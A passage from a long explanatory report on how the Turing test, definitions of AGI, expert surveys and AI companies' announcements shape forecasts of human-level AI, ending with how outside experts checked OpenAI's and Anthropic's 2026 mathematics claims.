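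They then ran Turing's three-party game and released the results as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human. A typical game contained only eight messages.

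Some of the language models received only the rules, some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. As a control, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If interrogators had chosen ELIZA about half the time, a score of 50 percent would have meant only that they were guessing. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system over the real human.

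| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a replication with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

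Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 fulfilled Turing's forecast overall, about 25 years late. Interrogators identified the human in only 64 percent of its games, although students did so in 72 percent, slightly too often to fulfill it. Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent of games and made small talk in 61 percent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style, and not knowing something was one of the better signs of being human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

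The 73 percent figure is odd because interrogators who couldn't tell the witnesses apart would choose the machine half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a perfect imitation should never do better than that. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, so one human witness might also regularly beat another. GPT-4.5 matched interrogators' idea of a human better than the actual humans did, perhaps because it, unlike them, had been told to play a shy 19-year-old.

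### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test "barely made the news", and attributes this to a habit of raising the bar after each success. That understates the coverage. Shein (2025), in *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges*, reported within days that GPT-4.5 had "definitively beaten" the test, and posts about it spread widely on X. Still, the response was small for a result that people had awaited for 75 years. Some researchers promptly retired the test. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) cited the pass in April and said the test's historical role was "coming to an end", but also ran its own Turing test on art criticism.

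Some evidence supports the charge of goalpost-moving. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, objected that the researchers had set the bar "artificially low" and that a machine should have to fool a trained judge for hours (Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*). But Turing himself suggested five minutes and an average interrogator. Marcus also wrote that ELIZA had beaten ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona prompt, but their scores of 23 and 21 percent were too close to show a difference.

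But Marcus has a good answer to the broader charge. He had already dismissed the test in 2014, when Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. He wrote that the result showed how easily people can be fooled, and proposed a harder test in which a machine would answer questions about television programmes it hadn't seen before. He also quotes Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the Turing test was "not a sensible goal" for AI. Even Jones and Bergen had mentioned its "known limitations as a test of intelligence" in 2023, when GPT-4 still scored below the human witnesses.

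Critics who made the same objection for decades did not invent it to avoid admitting defeat, though the objection may still be mistaken. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces six common criticisms of the test largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, and argues that four of them fail on a careful reading of Turing's paper.

The standard for AI can appear to change even when nobody has changed their mind. Enthusiasts propose a test, a machine passes it, and sceptics who never accepted the test explain why it doesn't matter. To a newspaper reader, it looks as if "the experts" have changed the rules. Only people who changed their own standard have moved the goalposts, such as someone who treated the Turing test as decisive until 2025 and then stopped.

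### Fair and unfair revisions

Two questions can help judge whether a particular change to the definition is fair. The first is whether the person had said in advance that passing the test would be enough to count as AI. The second is whether they object because the machine fails at other tasks or only because a machine passed.

A critic who never said that playing chess well was enough to show intelligence can fairly object that Deep Blue can't do anything else. A critic who did say so can still fairly make that objection, but should admit that the original claim was wrong and be less confident in their next test. "That's just pattern matching" is unfair by itself, because it could be said of any success. It becomes fair when the critic names something that pattern matching could not do, so that a machine could later prove the critic wrong.

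Enthusiasts can also cheat, by abandoning a test that machines keep failing. The philosopher Larry Hauser instead accepted the failure in a paper written just after Turing's deadline (Hauser (2001), in *Look who's moving the goal posts now*). He argued that the "abject failure" of Turing's forecast about the game showed that the test was not too easy, and gave reason to doubt that human-level AI would come soon. Hauser thought Turing's other forecast had succeeded, because people now talked of computers thinking. He took this as support for the view that computers already had some intelligence and would eventually think at a human level.

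Anyone who treats a failed test as evidence that advanced AI is further away must also treat a pass as evidence that it is closer. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and gives a machine a 25 percent chance of passing the Turing test in the next ten. If a failure would lower the first estimate to 10 percent, a pass must raise it to 50 percent, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, must equal the current estimate (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20). If the forecaster later learns that the test measures small talk more than reasoning, they can give the pass less weight, but they should also give less weight to the earlier failures.

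### What this does to timelines

A forecaster who stops counting a task as a real sign of intelligence once a machine can do it will never see any progress. Such a forecaster would drop chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and conversation in 2025, and the remaining tasks would always be ones machines can't do. Human-level AI will therefore look equally distant every year, even the year before it arrives, because the forecaster no longer counts what machines have achieved.

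A forecaster who takes each success as proof of general ability makes the opposite mistake. Such a forecaster would have expected in 1997 that Deep Blue's successors would run companies, and in 2011 that Watson would practise medicine.

The remedy for both is to keep a record of every success, the conditions of the test, and what the same system could not do. That record shows that single systems have become broader, which neither forecaster would notice. Deep Blue played only chess, and even AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and interrogators in Jones and Bergen's two-party game took it for a human about half the time. None of these results proves general intelligence, and people had reasonable objections to each, but the fair objection that Deep Blue could do nothing else no longer applied to GPT-4.

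## How much does the definition of AGI change the forecast date?

GPT-4 could do far more kinds of task than Deep Blue, but whether it was general enough to count as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023 two well-known computer scientists declared that AGI had already arrived. AI researchers surveyed the same year gave machines an even chance of being able to do every human job by 2116. The dates are so far apart partly because the two groups disagree about the technology and partly because the dates refer to different milestones.

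### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions of AGI, quotes his description of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The systems he described would also reason with general knowledge and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

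Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term AGI among computer scientists from 2001. They used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, dropping both the comparison with the brain and the physical work. Morris and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

At the time, only a small group of outsiders championed AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel recalling that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed "a nutcase". Goertzel and his allies never expected progress to stop at the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point". Then companies adopted the term, and reaching the human level became legally and financially important.

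### Rival definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists already measure the value of work, but a forecaster still has to guess whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or money, and whether building and nursing count. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI had physical work in mind, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value. On that reading, laws or reluctant customers could delay "AGI" for years after a machine was able to do the work.

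Morris and colleagues propose a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates the range of tasks a system can do and, separately, how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person at most non-physical tasks. It is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" at the 99th. Above that is superintelligence, which outperforms everyone.

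"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI in September 2023 because they wrote short essays competently but were weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts. It described the next level, Competent, which no system had reached, as the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI, and placed OpenAI's definition two levels above that, at Exceptional. A forecast of "AGI" could therefore refer to a 2023 chatbot or to a system that beats 99 percent of skilled people at most mental work.

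In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with a single score out of 100, where 100 means AGI. The score covers ten abilities, worth 10 points each, which they chose using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a division of human intelligence into broad abilities based on about a century of test results. To score an AI, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people.

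| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A system needs full marks in everything to count as AGI, so the date depends on the slowest ability, whose progress the total doesn't show. The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and a straight line through the two scores would reach 100 around the start of 2029. That line is a poor guide because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so these could add nothing more, and three other abilities had not improved at all. The models still scored zero for storing new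 long-term memories.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticises the equal weights for a similar reason. A model could score 90 out of 100 without retaining anything new, and Reynolds doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. Developers partly compensate for this inability to retain new information by letting a model read a very long text at once or look things up in stored documents.

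Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score doesn't measure specialised professional knowledge or directly predict automation. A model could score 100 and still not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI.

### The claim that AGI arrived in 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that generality was the essential property of AGI and that language models already had it. The models could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages, and some could work with pictures and sound. They could also attempt a new task from a description or a few examples, whereas earlier systems did only what engineers had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose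 electronic computer.

Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but reply that a system must also perform well. A model that can attempt any mathematics problem but can't reliably solve it does not yet qualify as AGI. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) described the claim that AGI had arrived as part of a long history of breathless predictions. His definition requires reliability comparable to a person's.

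The dispute is therefore more about whether general intelligence requires reliability than about what the models of 2023 could do. The comparison with ENIAC is reasonable for a historian looking for the first of its kind. It is less useful to someone planning a career or drafting a law, because the effects they care about depend heavily on how often the machine is right.

| Source | What counts as AGI | Had AI reached it? |
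|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Charter sets no test |
| Morris and colleagues | Matching the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks (Competent level) | Not by September 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Performing competently at a very wide range of information tasks, including new ones | Yes, by 2023 |

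### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies".

The charter's definition was too vague for such a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement the companies had made the year before. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they may not reflect it. Competition could hold down the profits of a system that does most human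 work, and a company could earn $100 billion from software that does much less.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but those rights would be exclusive only until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, so the payments depended on a question that researchers had argued over for decades.

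Six months later, the companies removed the AGI clause, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, and a person familiar with its position said it could now collect its share "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

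Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) points out that the expert panel was also removed and that OpenAI no longer has to announce whether it has reached AGI. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, the claim no longer affected Microsoft's rights, and no panel had to check it.

### One survey, two dates

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts show how much a definition can matter, because the same kind of expert answers two similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

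In one survey, researchers asked 1,714 participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about "full automation of labour", meaning that for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and both excluded work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

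Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50 percent probability in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years.

The second date was more than sixty years later than the first in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This gap is hard to explain because every job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or at least come close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they describe several differences that may have mattered.

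People in the labour group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the labour group may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. Some participants may also think of a job as more than a collection of tasks.

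Another result from the survey makes it plausible that wording affects forecasts. Half the participants named the years by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. The rest were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

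The size of the gap also depends on which probability a reader looks at. In the survey, the dates for a 10 percent chance were only ten years apart: 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation. Someone preparing for an early arrival would get a fairly similar warning from either question. But news reports usually quote the 50 percent dates, which are the furthest apart.

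AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a newer round of its survey, held in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers now gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098. The date for high-level machine intelligence was five years earlier than in the previous round, but the answers to the two questions were still 56 years apart.

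The new figures come from only about 10 percent of the invited researchers, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. Their underrepresentation may affect both dates, but it doesn't explain why the two differ so much.

### Definitions that a forecaster can check

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update forecasts, tries to avoid vague definitions by listing tests. It has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". In each case a single system must meet all the criteria.

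| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns require common sense to interpret | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
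| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

In late July 2026, Metaculus's forecasters expected the weaker AI system in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032. Both forecasts come from the same website and largely the same people, so most of this four-year gap presumably comes from the criteria. Some of it is probably there because only the stronger question requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

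AI systems have met parts of both lists. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 75th percentile, although outsiders can't check how many past exams it had trained on. Leading models have averaged more than 90 percent on MMLU, but the question also requires a minimum score in every subject. GPT-5's success in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations is good evidence that AI can pass the weaker Turing test, but much weaker evidence that it can pass a two-hour test with a determined judge. We can infer little from exam scores about how a system would do on the video game, which tests how quickly it learns, and nothing about how it would do on the model car.

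A forecast with checkable criteria predicts when AI will pass a particular set of tests. A system might pass them all without being much use at work, or transform the economy before anyone tests whether it can build a model car, but people can at least find out whether the forecast was right.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report marks its own forecasts each year, and judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the 2027 forecast doesn't define AGI, so nobody knows how to mark it. Lee contrasts it with the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for a demanding, explicit definition was 2050.

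### How many researchers think AGI already exists?

AI researchers still disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the researchers polled, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible.

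The 22.3 percent comes to 23 people. Even if the poll's sample were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The respondents had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed, and they worked in quite different areas. Those with strong opinions may also have been more willing to answer. The poll can't show what share of all AI researchers believe AGI has arrived, but it shows that the belief is no longer confined to a few well-known people. Four scholars at UC San Diego have also argued in a Nature comment that AGI has arrived, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California.

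The definition also leaves respondents to judge how wide a model's range must be, and whether "as well as a well-trained person" refers to its typical answer or its worst one. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model has done and still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

### The bar moves both ways

Critics who stop counting a task once a machine can do it raise the bar for AGI. Others set a standard that people might not meet. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, have read far less and still learn and reason much better. This may be an excellent research goal, and Bach may always have held it, but anyone who defines AGI this way should expect a later date than someone who only requires a machine to match a well-educated adult.

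Companies and investors can also define AGI in ways that make it easier to claim. The $100 billion test let Microsoft and OpenAI decide whether AGI had been reached without showing that a machine could do most human work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, which makes it hard for anyone to show that a system falls short. Hanna and Bender quote his remark in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) and argue that definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe movement.

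The Microsoft contract is good evidence for their view, but some other definitions fit it less well. In the same year that Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, announced that AGI was here, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind said that no system had reached Competent AGI. Hendrycks, Marcus and their co-authors scored OpenAI's newest model 43 points short of AGI on their scale.

Some of the larger promises about AGI have started to shift to superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence was the next goal. A company that talks this way can declare AGI early because it has moved its promises of cures and riches to superintelligence.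 Readers who still associate those promises with AGI will think the company has claimed much more than it has.

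## What do AI companies gain from announcements, and how do they shape them?

A company can profit from promising AGI without building it. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the public offering the biggest in history and puts the company's value at around $1.5 trillion. That is about 46 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the $16.3 billion it made in the first half of the year. Revenue had grown 1,300 percent in a year, and buyers had to believe that growth would continue, whether or not they believed in AGI.

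### Who the announcements are for

AI companies use investors' money to pay for computers before they know what the next model will earn. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives OpenAI's value in April 2025 as $300 billion. Seventeen months later, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at nearly five times that value. OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public before 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz), so it still has to impress public investors.

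Founders and suppliers gain too. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold nearly $2 billion of their own shares in the November sale. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock, so excitement about AI can raise both its sales and the value of its investments. Exaggeration also has a downside, because an overvalued company eventually disappoints its shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best advice he had received about the sale was "Never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth."

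Announcements can help AI companies win customers, few of whom can compare models thoroughly. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic turned advanced mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing". Hardly any customers need a theorem about fluids, but many might assume that a model that can prove one can also do their accounting.

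Announcements may help a company recruit people with rare skills, since someone with several large offers may well choose the company that seems closest to AGI. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though he had his own reasons for describing a competitor this way.

Governments can give AI companies contracts, building permits and favourable rules. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of an AGI race with China helps justify projects on this scale.

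### How a promise can help to fulfil itself

The central idea in the sociology of expectations is that a promise about a technology can attract the money and people needed to fulfil it. Moore's law is a familiar example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers and their suppliers planned around the forecast, and each invested partly because it expected its competitors to keep up.

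Belsunces Gonçalves describes a similar loop in AI. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as they get larger. ChatGPT's success made that evidence more convincing, and investors paid for larger models. A company's claim can therefore be hype when it is made and still attract money that helps produce the missing evidence. But funding helps only if a shortage of money is what holds the project back, and MD Anderson's $60 million did not turn Watson into a good cancer adviser.

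Belsunces Gonçalves calls the promises about AGI "deep hype". Ordinary hype is about a product that people can soon try, whereas deep hype is about transforming civilisation at some indefinite time. Hardly anyone can check such a promise now, so it can keep attracting investment for many years. Vague promises are also easier to maintain after a failure than specific ones. A company that promises a new kind of insulin is in trouble if the insulin doesn't work, but a company that promises AGI can change the date, the definition or the expected benefit.

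The paper says that shifting forecasts of AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the dates of many forecasts and funding rounds. The paper also treats AGI as a technically infeasible fiction, which does not follow from its account of hype. Companies would have the same reasons to promise AGI whether it were three years away or impossible, so a forecaster can learn very little about the date from their motives.

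### Google's Gemini video

A company can mislead people with a real result. On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a six-minute video in which a person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures, while Gemini appears to watch and reply aloud almost immediately. Google then told Bloomberg that it had made the video by giving the model still images and typed prompts. In a note under the video, Google disclosed only that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays.

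In one scene the person silently makes three hand shapes, and Gemini announces that they are playing rock, paper, scissors. Google's own account of the prompts shows that the model received all three pictures together, with a question about what the person was doing and the hint "it's a game". Recognising the game from these clues took real ability, but it is much easier than following a live scene and deciding when to speak.

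Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 5 percent the day after the launch, though investors were reacting to the new models as well as the video. Within about a year, Google and OpenAI both offered assistants that could talk about live video. The ability therefore arrived about a year later than viewers who believed the demonstration thought, but sooner than others expected when they concluded that it was far off because Google had staged the demonstration.

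### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64 percent of votes between the two.

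*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Votes are partly a matter of luck, so equally good versions get different scores, and the highest of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted models to the real site and found that testing several versions could give an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

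The site's operators replied that the simulation overstated the effect. If the versions really differ in quality, a company that picks the highest scorer has mostly picked a better model. This reply is fair as long as the company releases the version it tested. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, but that score belonged to an experimental version adjusted for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

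### Claims made before checking

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

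Finding a forgotten proof in a large, badly indexed literature is useful, and it improved Bloom's list. But discovering a new proof takes a different ability. A forecaster who confused the two would have thought AI research was further along than it was, a mistake that one message to Bloom would have prevented.

### Who did the work?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a research group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. The system may be just as interesting to biologists either way, but completing a discovery with the help of four years of other people's work is much weaker evidence that machines can do research alone. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders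 would need to see what information it received and when.

A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI denied all the allegations (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, 2026). Alpöge works for Anthropic, so both sides had a commercial interest in who got the credit. OpenAI says it put millions of dollars' worth of computing into such problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

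### How OpenAI's mathematics claims stand after checking

Many of the 2026 mathematics claims came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Even if the proof is valid, people still have to check whether the formal theorem means the same as the sentence in the announcement.

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on a call with reporters on 8 September 2026, before outsiders had seen the proof, according to Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026). The company said its unreleased model had shown that solutions to the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026), meaning that they stop behaving sensibly after a finite time. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then compared the written proof with the Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes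 lost in translation* (2026), they identified places where the two differ, including an estimate that is weaker in the Lean code.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. There is a separate dispute over whether the result deserves the $1 million prize for the problem. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify only through a controversial loophole.

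On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised another 14. These numbers are small, but mathematicians had examined only some of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the results have no Lean proof, and those concern him most.

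*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The company claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 6 percent of all those the model attempted. An earlier announcement reported a 45 percent success rate, though perhaps on easier problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures too, which would show what kinds of problem the model can't solve. But even 6 percent is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved.

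OpenAI handled its next physics result more cautiously. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the press release didn't say exactly what OpenAI had proved. The company had given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and let them decide when to release it.

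On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The result covers only half of another $1 million problem. The other half, called the mass gap, requires showing that the theory predicts no massless particles. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that a proof is "pretty far off", but he called the new result a "very important milestone".

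OpenAI chose the committee, but its members still found faults. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish the claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also say that the proof doesn't properly credit earlier work. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

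Several other claims are at earlier stages. The table includes Anthropic's claims for comparison and draws on 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) and *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

| Claim in 2026 | Company | Outside checking |
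|---|---|---|
| Proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, in geometry (October) | OpenAI | Unfinished in late November; the argument is hard to understand |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, is false (October) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Experts had yet to give a verdict in early November |
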